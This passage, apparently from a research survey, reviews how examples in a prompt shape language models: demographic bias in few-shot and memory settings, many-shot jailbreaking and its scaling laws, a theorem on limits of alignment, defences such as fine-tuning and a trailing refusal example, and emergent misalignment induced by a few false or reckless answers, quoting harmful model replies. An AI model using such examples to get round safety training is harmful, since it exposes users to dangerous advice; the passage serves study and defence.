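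| Test | No examples | Random | Balanced | Disadvantaged group only | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 26.2 | 14.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 21.0 |
| Income, by race | 21.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 23.6 | 21.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 25.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | 60.8 | 39.3 | 55.1 | 50.5 | 23.5 |
| Default, by sex | 8.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Default, by age | 1.8 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 7.3 |

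Random examples narrowed the gap in five of the six tests. Each of the three deliberate strategies beat random examples in only two tests. Flipped labels did best on reoffending by race, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The choice between kinds of example was no clearer with GPT-5, a stronger model. On income by race, its gap was 16.3 points without examples and between 14.1 and 17.4 points with these four kinds.

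Li and colleagues argue that earlier studies reported better results partly because their test sets had artificially equal numbers of each group and label. On income by sex, the average parity gap of the strategies they tested was 7.4 points on such a test set and 16.2 on one with natural proportions. However, men in the natural data are more often high earners, so even a perfect model would have a larger parity gap there. The equal opportunity difference, which allows for this, hardly changed (9.3 and 8.9 points). On income by race, it rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points, so their argument holds for race.

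Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, had already found that no method of choosing examples helped consistently. They tested twelve models on inferring people's occupations from biographies, judging the sentiment of tweets and detecting toxic posts. Besides using no examples, they tried five ways of choosing ten:

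- at random
- by similarity to the test case
- for variety of content
- from the same demographic group as the person in the test case
- with equal numbers from each group

The study measured the largest difference between groups in the share of cases the model got right for a given label. Adding random examples improved overall performance about 70% of the time but widened this difference about 60% of the time. Of the five methods for choosing examples, picking similar ones did best on average, but not as well as using no examples. On toxic posts, random examples narrowed the difference from 29 points to 16 in Flan-UL2 and widened it from 6.5 to 29 in Llama2-13B-chat.

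To the researchers' surprise, examples from the same group as the test case did worst on average. Hu and colleagues' results had suggested the opposite. In their data, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 62% of high-earning women when the examples were of women, and 66% of high-earning men when the examples were of men. Giving each person examples from their own group should therefore leave a gap of 4 points, compared with 12.5 when everyone gets the examples of women. Evidently, an approach that works for one model and dataset may not work for another.

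### Learning to answer "Unknown"

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tests for bias when a prompt only hints at someone's group, for example by mentioning that a person "has wrinkles" or "prays namaz". The model then has to answer a question such as which of two people is forgetful or which is a criminal. In the ambiguous cases, the context gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "Unknown".

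The bias score for these cases has two parts:

bias = (share of answers other than "Unknown") × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If a model always names someone and half of its answers fit, the score is zero. If all of them fit, it is 1.

Eight open models had an average bias score of 0.31 when the prompt hinted at a demographic group and 0.05 when it named the group. Instructions to be fair reduced the score for hinted groups to 0.13, and adding five examples to those instructions reduced it to 0.06. Bias about caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia, was the most persistent. It fell from 0.60 to 0.23, and in Llama-3.3-70B it was still 0.56 after the examples were added.

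The examples worked largely by getting the models to answer "Unknown" in ambiguous cases, which they did 89% of the time, up from 27%. Dividing the average bias by the share of other answers gives a rough value for 2s − 1, which was about 0.42 (0.31/0.73) at first and 0.55 (0.06/0.11) with the examples. These are ratios of averages, so the apparent increase may mean nothing, but there is no sign that the remaining answers became less stereotyped. The models seem to have learned a norm of not guessing while keeping the same associations. That norm is valuable, but it won't help in tasks such as ranking applicants, where a model has to name someone.

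### Bias stored in memory

Many assistants now save notes or excerpts from conversations and retrieve them later. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 exchanges between a user and such an assistant. In some runs, up to 30% of the user's questions came with a prejudiced remark, though the questions themselves were legitimate. The user might blame a bad experience on some group, express patronising concern for its members, or present a stereotype as a statistic. These questions went into memory along with the assistant's replies.

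Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the assistant score people from 0 to 100 on matters such as pay, trustworthiness and cultural fit. The descriptions were identical except for the person's group. The measure of bias was the standard deviation of the groups' average scores:

bias = √[(1/K) Σ (sₖ − s̄)²]

Here K is the number of groups, sₖ is the average score for group k, and s̄ is the mean of those averages. If two groups average 60 and 50, the bias is 5 points.

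When prejudiced remarks were most frequent, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points over 80 exchanges, depending on the memory system. Closed models such as GPT-5-mini changed little. The small Llama-3.2-3B also changed little, perhaps because it generally used its context less.

When Ma and colleagues used remarks about only one kind of group, bias about other kinds increased in 70% of the pairs they checked, compared with about half expected by chance. Remarks about poor people, for example, often led to lower scores for racial minorities in hiring. Remarks about older people tended to reduce the other biases, possibly because they made the model focus on speed and efficiency.

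These memories differ from ordinary demonstrations because the prejudice is in the user's words, and the assistant's replies may not express it. The spread to other groups still matters here because a remark about poor people contains no stereotype about race. The model must have supplied the racial part itself, either from its existing associations or by becoming more willing to judge people by their group.

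### Does composition transmit bias or scale it?

If examples transmit bias, they can give a model a bias it didn't have. Alternatively, they might only enlarge or shrink the bias already there. Suppose the employer's model, without examples, invites 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. On either account, the uneven set, with six men and two women invited, might widen this gap, and a reversed set might narrow it. But if examples only scale the existing bias, the reversed set can never make the model favour women, and no set can create a gap in a model that starts without one.

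Most of the experiments can't settle this. *DecodingTrust* and Li and colleagues report gaps but not their direction, so a model that had started to favour women would look the same as one that still favoured men. *DecodingTrust* also didn't test examples in which the women were the high earners.

Sivakumar and colleagues report the direction of the bias for each occupation, and their results are evidence against pure scaling. With the reweighted anti-stereotypical examples, the bias in the clear sentences changed direction for many occupations, including strongly male ones such as carpenter, which shrinking alone can't explain. In the ambiguous sentences, the biases shrank but kept their direction, which looks more like scaling.

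Both results could be explained if the examples push the model's answers modestly in the direction they show. A modest push would often reverse the bias in the clear sentences, which averaged only 7.3%, but would only reduce the bias in the ambiguous sentences, which averaged 48.7%. The correlation across occupations would also stay high, as it did in the invented figures for the carpenter and the nurse. If so, the composition of examples does transmit bias, but usually too weakly to replace a strong bias from training. The evidence for this explanation comes from one small model and one task.

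The employer also needs to know which group the model favours without examples, since this differs between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent matched résumés to fourteen models. The only one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points, and the direction of the bias shifted in later generations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) concludes from earlier audits that higher scores for women are now widespread. Examples that favour women might therefore correct an older model's bias but make a newer model more unfair. To find out, the employer could run the same applications with no examples, with the balanced set and with its own set, and record which group the model favours each time.

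## How many examples it takes to outweigh safety training

A safety-trained model usually keeps refusing harmful requests even when its prompt includes a handful of examples in which an assistant complies with them. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed that hundreds of such examples can outweigh the safety training in models from several companies, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. (A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent.) Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports tests with up to 256 examples.

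The researchers chose these examples deliberately, so the results provide little evidence about how often examples have such effects by accident. But the researchers also measured how the influence of examples grows with their number, which matters even when examples accumulate unintentionally, as in an agent's long history.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, averaged over many requests, and found that it followed a power law:

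NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. With one example, n^(−α) equals 1, so the formula gives C + K, and a larger C means the model starts out less likely to comply. The exponent α is the rate at which the model learns from examples, since each doubling of n divides the first term by 2^α. K stays the same however many examples are added, so if it is above zero, the probability of complying levels off below 100%.

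Suppose that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With 16 examples, the negative log-likelihood is 8/√16, or 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 13.5%. The other columns show what would happen if further training changed one of the three numbers:

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C doubled to 16 | α halved to 0.25 | K raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
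| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 37% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% | 3.9% |

Doubling C makes a harmful answer far less likely when the prompt has few examples, but the model still reaches every probability in the first column with four times as many examples. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α). Halving α doesn't change the probability after one example but lowers it substantially after a thousand. If K is 3, the probability stays below 5% however many examples the prompt contains.

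These are typical probabilities of particular harmful answers. A model can word a harmful answer in many ways, so the share of requests it complies with may be much higher.

### Harmless tasks and larger models

The same kind of law held for harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that models comply with harmful requests through ordinary in-context learning. Similar curves can have different causes, but if the mechanism is the same, a defence that stops a model learning from harmful examples may also stop it learning from useful ones.

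Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples. In the invented case, if the exponent α were 0.75 instead of 0.5, reaching a probability of 37% would take 16 examples instead of 64.

### What training changed

Anil and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly while models went through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised C, but neither lowered α or significantly changed K. Training therefore had roughly the effect shown in the table's second column. The model became much safer when the prompt contained few examples, but adding more examples still reduced that safety at about the same rate as before.

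They then trained models to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. C rose again and α hardly changed. But after the supervised version of this training, examples of harmless answers stopped having much effect, presumably because the model already gave such answers without them.

A higher C may be enough protection when the context window is short. But if α is 0.5, a window sixteen times longer offsets a fourfold increase in C, and windows have grown more than sixteenfold since 2023.

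### A Bayesian law

A power law describes the curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived an alternative from Bayes' rule. They treat the model as an ideal learner, like the one that weighed two rules for labelling reviews, but with behaviours in place of rules. If + marks the behaviour in the examples and − marks the alternatives, the probability of another answer like the examples is

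p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(rn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(rn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(rn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(rn)]

The priors ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the weights of the behaviours before any examples. P⁺ is the probability of such an answer under the behaviour in the examples, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives. The efficiency r allows one example to count for more or less than one full update. (Arora and colleagues write K for it, but it has nothing to do with the K in the power law.)

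The formula is a weighted average of P⁺ and P⁻. The weights start at odds of ρ⁺ to ρ⁻, and each example multiplies those odds by (P⁺/P⁻)^r. Suppose P⁺ is 0.8, P⁻ is 0.4 and r is 1, so that each example doubles the odds. If harmful compliance has a prior of one in a thousand, ten examples bring its weight to about 51%. If safety training cuts the prior to one in a million, it takes twenty examples to reach about the same weight.

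On this account, cutting the prior by a factor of 1,000 adds only ten to the number of examples needed. Under the power law, raising C multiplies that number. Both laws allow training to change the starting point without changing the rate of learning, but they can give very different forecasts of how many examples it takes to overcome the protection.

### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

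To test the law where they knew the right answer, Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on strings of symbols generated in equal proportions by five simple random processes. The priors they fitted to these models should therefore have been equal, and they were roughly so, though noisy.

They then tried to suppress four of the processes. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on the fifth. In another, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one output to another. Finally, they gave the models examples from a suppressed process and checked whether the process reappeared in their output.

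After a small amount of fine-tuning, the fitted priors had moved strongly towards the favoured process, but the models retained their knowledge of the suppressed ones, so prompt examples could restore those processes. The priors shifted abruptly, and larger models needed more training before this happened. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered P⁺ for the suppressed processes, which means the models were losing that knowledge. DPO damaged the models' knowledge of all five processes, including the one it was meant to favour.

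Fine-tuning can therefore do more than change a starting point, at least in toy models. But the largest fine-tuning runs used as much data as the original training. Arora and colleagues suggest that companies may spend too little on instruction tuning, compared with pretraining, for it to have the same effect.

They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and on three tests of personality traits. The tuned version had lower fitted priors for the unsafe behaviours. But with enough examples, the weight on those behaviours approached its maximum in both versions. This agrees with the result Anil and colleagues got using a different law and a different family of models.

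How much the fitted priors mean depends on how well the law fits. These are its average errors beside those of the power law and of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with no theory behind it. Each figure is a typical error as a fraction of the average probability:

| Curves to fit | Power | Logistic | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models before suppression | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| The same, predicted from the first 5% of points | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
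| Toy models after fine-tuning | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| Toy models after DPO | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| Seven real models, 1 to 405 billion parameters | 0.168 | 0.160 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, which a developer would want to do after testing a model with only a few examples. Otherwise the laws fitted about equally well, and most differences between them on real models were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

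There is direct evidence that language models do not learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian learner would. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner's forecasts must have when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner gives "yes" a probability of 30% and then sees further answers drawn from its own predictions, its forecast may move up or down but must stay at 30% on average. Falck and colleagues found violations in three experiments, and also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it should. Order effects in classification tasks are further evidence, since an ideal learner would ignore the order of independent examples. The fitted priors are probably best read as a convenient summary of where a curve starts.

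### A theorem about the limits of training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain premises, no training that leaves some chance of bad behaviour can make a model safe against every prompt. The premises are:

1. Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
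2. The model's probabilities for whole texts are a mixture, P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊. P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and the weight w is above zero.
3. The bad component stays bad. After any prompt at all, the average score of its next sentence is at most γ, a number below zero.
4. The components stay distinguishable. However much text the bad component has produced, the log-probability of its next sentence is on average more than β nats higher under P₋ than under P₊.

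Because the mixture covers whole texts, a prompt s changes the weights of the components by Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after s = [w/(1 − w)] × [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

The last fraction grows quickly if s is typical of the bad component. Each sentence adds more than β nats to its logarithm on average, which amounts to multiplying the odds by at least e^β. However small w is, enough such sentences will make up for it, and the model will then behave like P₋. For any small margin ε, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the average score of the next sentence below γ + ε, and that it needs no more than about

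(1/β) × [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences. If β is 5, ε is 0.1 and w is one in a million, this comes to 3.5 sentences. Reducing w another millionfold, to one in a trillion, raises the figure only to 6.3. As in the Bayesian law, large reductions in the prior buy small delays.

The same reasoning applies to some common precautions. Generating 100 answers and using only the best-behaved one adds ln(100)/β to the bound, which is less than one sentence if β is 5. Putting well-behaved text at the start of the prompt helps more, because the bound grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own good replies have a similar effect, since each one is further evidence for the well-behaved component.

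### Objections to the premises

We could split almost any model's probabilities into a mixture of good and bad components, for instance by sorting the sources of its training text into good and bad. It is much harder to find a component that stays bad after every possible prompt, since most sources of rude or harmful text are polite in some settings. The fact that a model gives nearly every sentence some small probability doesn't establish that it contains such a component.

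Nobody has extracted such a component from a real model. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to show a negative trait. From experiments on traits such as low agreeableness, they estimated that ln(1/w) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20, which puts the bound between one and seven sentences. They also found that the chat model's behaviour changed after roughly the number of sentences the theory predicts. This shows that the mechanism can work when a suitable component exists, but it is weaker evidence that Llama contains one.

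Distinguishability is also doubtful. Training might teach a model to treat a long run of harmful examples as a reason to refuse, and adding more would then stop favouring the bad component. But Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher for the chat model than for its pretrained version, which hints at the opposite. They conjecture that training may have made bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

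The conclusion concerns only the next sentence, and one bad sentence is not a complete harmful answer. The prompt must also fit in the context window, which could protect a model with a small enough w or a low β. The theorem does not cover a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks some of them.

If a real model kept refusing no matter how many harmful examples it saw, at least one of the theorem's premises would have to be false for that model. So the theorem doesn't rule out an effective defence, provided it changes more than just w.

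### Training that changed the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery report such a defence. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained many harmful or insulting replies followed by a proper one, and others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles. They also tested a filter that strips the special tokens marking user and assistant turns from whatever the user sends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers that followed the longest sets of bad examples, 48 in most tests and 28 in the third. These are the percentages it found appropriate:

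| Bad examples | Neither | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful answers, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful answers, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults in reply to harmless questions | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

The filter alone was enough for harmful requests but not for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect the filter would help larger models less. Fine-tuning worked in every case, including on the second and third sets, which were not in the training data.

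Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found. On a logarithmic scale, the slope for insults went from −0.013 to +0.001, so extra examples no longer made an insult more likely. For the first set of harmful requests, the slope after fine-tuning was still −0.011. From this, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would start to fail at about 256 examples, which would need a context window four times as long as its current one.

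Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and those of Anil and colleagues to their training data, which included prompts in the form they take after filtering. Without these prompts, the fine-tuned model's resistance did not extend beyond its training set. The number of examples used in training and testing may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained with at most ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 65 insults or 49 harmful answers and tested with no more than 48, so they never tested their model with more examples than it had been trained on. Testing a model with a longer window on several times as many examples would show whether the slope stays flat.

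The fine-tuning seems to do little harm to useful learning. With up to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model was as good as the original at working out an unexplained rule that turns ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens". But its training had included other tasks with number sequences, so this was a fairly easy test. The result is only weak evidence about whether the model can still pick up a harmless norm, such as a writing style, from earlier replies in a conversation.

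Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's general conversation score on MT-Bench (7.85 to 7.73), and the model refused fewer harmless requests. In long ordinary conversations, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. More varied conversations in the training data might fix this.

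### A single safety example

Examples can also make attacks less likely to succeed. When Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a prompt that contained 205 harmful examples, the share of successful attacks fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, though they did not measure how the warning affected performance on ordinary tasks.

Refusals work much better in another position. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed example, a harmful request and a refusal, after the user's final question. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, nominally with 32 harmful examples in the prompt:

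| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, one safety example | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

The undefended figures are less certain than they look, because elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's rate as 22.0% with 32 examples, rising to 39.5% only with longer prompts. With 32 to 256 harmful examples, the defended rates stayed at or below 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen.

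The safety example's effect depended almost entirely on its position. On HarmBench, Llama's rate was 58.0% when the example came first and 42.5% when the same example came in the middle of the harmful ones. Liu's single "dog" example likewise worked when it came last but not first, and neither result fits an ideal Bayesian learner.

Chen and colleagues explain their result by comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning. Harmful examples gradually shift the model's internal activity at the question, as if each were a small training step, and the refusal shifts it back. They write the shift as

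ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z·∇Lᵢ

where Z is the activity at the question, N is the number of harmful examples, η is the size of a step and Lᵢ is the training loss on example i. In two small models, the activity did move steadily from the region for harmful requests towards the region for harmless ones as N went from 1 to 16. But the formula divides the sum by N. If the examples are similar and η is fixed, sixteen of them should shift the activity no further than one, so the formula doesn't explain why more examples have more effect. A strong influence of the most recent text would account for the success of the last-placed refusal more simply.

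Adding the safety example had small measured side effects. Scores on seven tests of general ability and long-document work fell by at most 0.7 points in any of the four models. Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 9.0%, and Qwen's rate in another test rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra example added about 0.05 seconds per answer. These tests don't show what happens when a prompt contains many useful examples. A refusal placed between those examples and the answer could interrupt the pattern the user wants the model to follow. Running the parity task from Ackerman and Panickssery's study with the safety example added would be a simple way to check this.

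### Current models

Most of the models in these studies are old or small. The safety reports that companies now publish with new models, often called system cards, show mixed results. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs of many steps, and credits new safety training methods. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

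Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, but is slightly less resistant to harmful system prompts and to prefill, where someone else writes the opening words of the model's reply. Prefill resembles harmful examples in that both require the model to depart from bad text attributed to it.

Newer models' better results over long conversations are encouraging, but they could come from either a higher C or a lower α. If only C has risen, longer prompts will still overcome the safety training. Measuring how compliance changes with the number of examples, before and after safety training, would distinguish the two.

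## Broad misalignment from a few narrow examples

In emergent misalignment, a model that has seen narrow bad examples gives harmful answers to harmless questions on other subjects. This differs from a many-shot jailbreak, which ends with a request for something harmful. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the prompt contained just two false answers. One denied that all real numbers are real numbers, and the other claimed that all Millennials have a lot of student debt. The user then wrote "I have hangover help", and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking replied that the only cure was to drink more alcohol.

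A broadly misaligned model can still refuse harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice until it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The model showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongReject, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for emergent misalignment in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The question must be outside the subject of the bad data, the harmful content of the answer must be outside it too, and the change must not be just a loss of ability. Giving bad medical advice after seeing bad medical examples therefore doesn't count. They wrote this definition for fine-tuning, but the same conditions make sense for examples in a prompt.

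### The discovery in fine-tuning

Researchers discovered the effect by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". It also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although they had fine-tuned it only on programming tasks.

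Training on secure code didn't have this effect. In the original tests, training on the same kind of insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues concluded that the data must implicitly express malicious intent. They also fine-tuned a base model and varied the label for its side of the conversation. After training on insecure code, 58.2% of its answers were misaligned when the label was "Assistant", but 5.6% were when it was "User_2".

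*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

Examples in a prompt seemed safer. Betley and colleagues could not reproduce broad misalignment by putting up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's context, but they tried only that kind of example.

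### Sixteen examples and an unrelated question

Afonin and colleagues tested eleven models from four companies with examples of risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each example, a user asks an innocent question and gets a harmful answer. For instance, a user wants to open a savings account for a child's education, and the assistant suggests considering cryptocurrency instead. The prompt contained 16 examples from one domain, followed by a new question with the response left blank.

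The new questions came from a set of 48 on subjects such as boredom, roof repairs and whether humans should control AI. The researchers left out questions on the same topic as the examples (four for finance, seven for medicine and two for sports). GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 50.

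A second experiment used false answers that were not themselves harmful. They came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. One answer says that you can use a person's true name to curse them. The researchers read through the set and removed questions where a false answer could hurt someone. These are the misalignment rates in percent, with 16 examples in the prompt:

| Model | Bad advice | False but harmless answers |
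|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9 | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The paper also gives 3.4% for Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking after false answers.)

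When the prompts contained no examples, the judge flagged only one answer across all the models. In it, Gemini 3 Pro suggested legal ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn, such as a motion-activated sprinkler, and warned against setting traps. So the examples caused the misalignment in the Gemini and Grok models.

The list of excluded questions was fairly short. The hangover question was still used after the medical examples, although Wang and colleagues classify it as a health question. After sports examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash told a user to repair a three-storey roof without a harness because the adrenaline would help him focus, which is still advice about physical danger. But none of Liu and colleagues' 35 off-topic questions involved such subjects, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to them 28.6% of the time after eight finance examples and 31.4% after eight sports examples.

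### What the false answers teach

The TruthfulQA result is more worrying for ordinary users, who are much more likely to paste a few misconceptions into a prompt than a list of reckless investment tips. It may also have a mundane explanation. A model might pick up the norm "give the false answer", or "repeat what people wrongly believe", and apply it to a question where a false answer is dangerous. For example, many people wrongly believe that more alcohol cures a hangover. In another case, when a user who planned to go scuba diving without training asked what could go wrong, Gemini 3 Pro replied, "Nothing bad will happen."

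If models simply learned to say false things, any falsehoods should do. Afonin and colleagues compared three kinds of example, with these misalignment rates in percent:

| Examples | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 | Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical falsehoods | 3.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Conspiracy theories | 32.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Bad advice | 21.4 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

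Conspiracy theories had much more effect than logical falsehoods in Gemini and Grok, perhaps because they suggest a certain sort of speaker. But the difference could also be because it is easier to see how a conspiracy theorist would answer a question about AI than how to apply "not all positive numbers are positive" to it. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that individually harmless facts can also shift a model's persona.

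Mixing true answers in with the false ones greatly reduced misalignment. Gemini 3 Pro's misalignment rate was 24.2% when every example was false, 7.9% when a quarter were true, and 1.6% when half were. Grok 4's rate fell more gradually, from 7.7% to 6.4% and then 2.5%. In Gemini, as with the prompts in which every label was "cat", a pattern had a much stronger effect when it had no exceptions. Accidental errors in a real prompt will usually have correct material around them, so the figures in the first table probably overstate the practical risk. Afonin and colleagues also say this, but they note that even a rate below 1% would affect many people if hundreds of millions use a model.

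### Number of examples, size and reasoning

Two false answers were enough to produce some misaligned responses. In Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, the rate rose as the number of examples increased from 2 to 32, more steeply in Gemini. With bad financial advice, however, Liu and colleagues found that the effect in their Gemini model was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts because the model refused more often. This may be because reckless advice becomes easier to recognise with more examples, while even a long list of misconceptions doesn't look especially dangerous. If so, longer prompts would not always make this problem worse, whereas they did with many-shot jailbreaks.

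Afonin and colleagues also made nine comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family. The larger model had a clearly higher rate in five, a clearly lower rate in one, and no clear difference in three. They conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible. The evidence is weaker than five out of nine suggests, because three of the five compare Qwen3 Max, with a rate of about 1%, to a smaller model that gave no misaligned answers. After bad advice, its rate of 1.1% was roughly four answers out of 390. The paper's method also assigns a margin of error of zero to a rate of zero, which makes small differences from zero look more certain than they are. The other two cases, in which Gemini 3 Pro had higher rates than Gemini 3 Flash, are more convincing. Overall, the comparisons support the weaker conclusion that size didn't protect these models.

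Reasoning before answering didn't protect them either. With false answers in the prompt, the rate rose from 1.8% to 4.5% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12.8% to 15.9% in Gemini 3 Flash when reasoning was switched on, though both differences could be due to chance. The reasoning versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Next also had higher rates than their ordinary versions after false answers. In the running-total task, by contrast, thinking made Qwen3 models immune to their own earlier mistakes. That task gave the model a definite sum to work out, whereas here reasoning may also help a model notice what the examples have in common.

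### Why insecure code had no effect

Afonin and colleagues also tested 64 examples of insecure code on two Gemini and two Qwen models. None of the models gave a misaligned answer. In the same test, 64 examples of bad advice produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 17%.

They suspect a format mismatch, since the examples were all code and the questions called for prose. When asked for hangover help after the code examples, Qwen3 Max began to write a web application. An answer like that can't show whether the model has become malicious.

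Fine-tuned models are sensitive to format in a similar way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python template. A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. They trained another copy on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

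The negative result for examples in GPT-4o's context may therefore be due more to the format of the questions than to a limit of in-context learning. Asking for the answers in a Python template, after examples of insecure code, would more fairly test whether such examples can cause broad misalignment as fine-tuning did.

### A conflict between safety and context

Afonin and colleagues considered two explanations for their results. Bad examples might change what a model classifies as harmful, much as people come to like things they have seen often. Alternatively, the model might still identify the harm but answer badly anyway. Training teaches it both to give safe answers and to follow patterns in its context, and these aims conflict after a run of bad examples.

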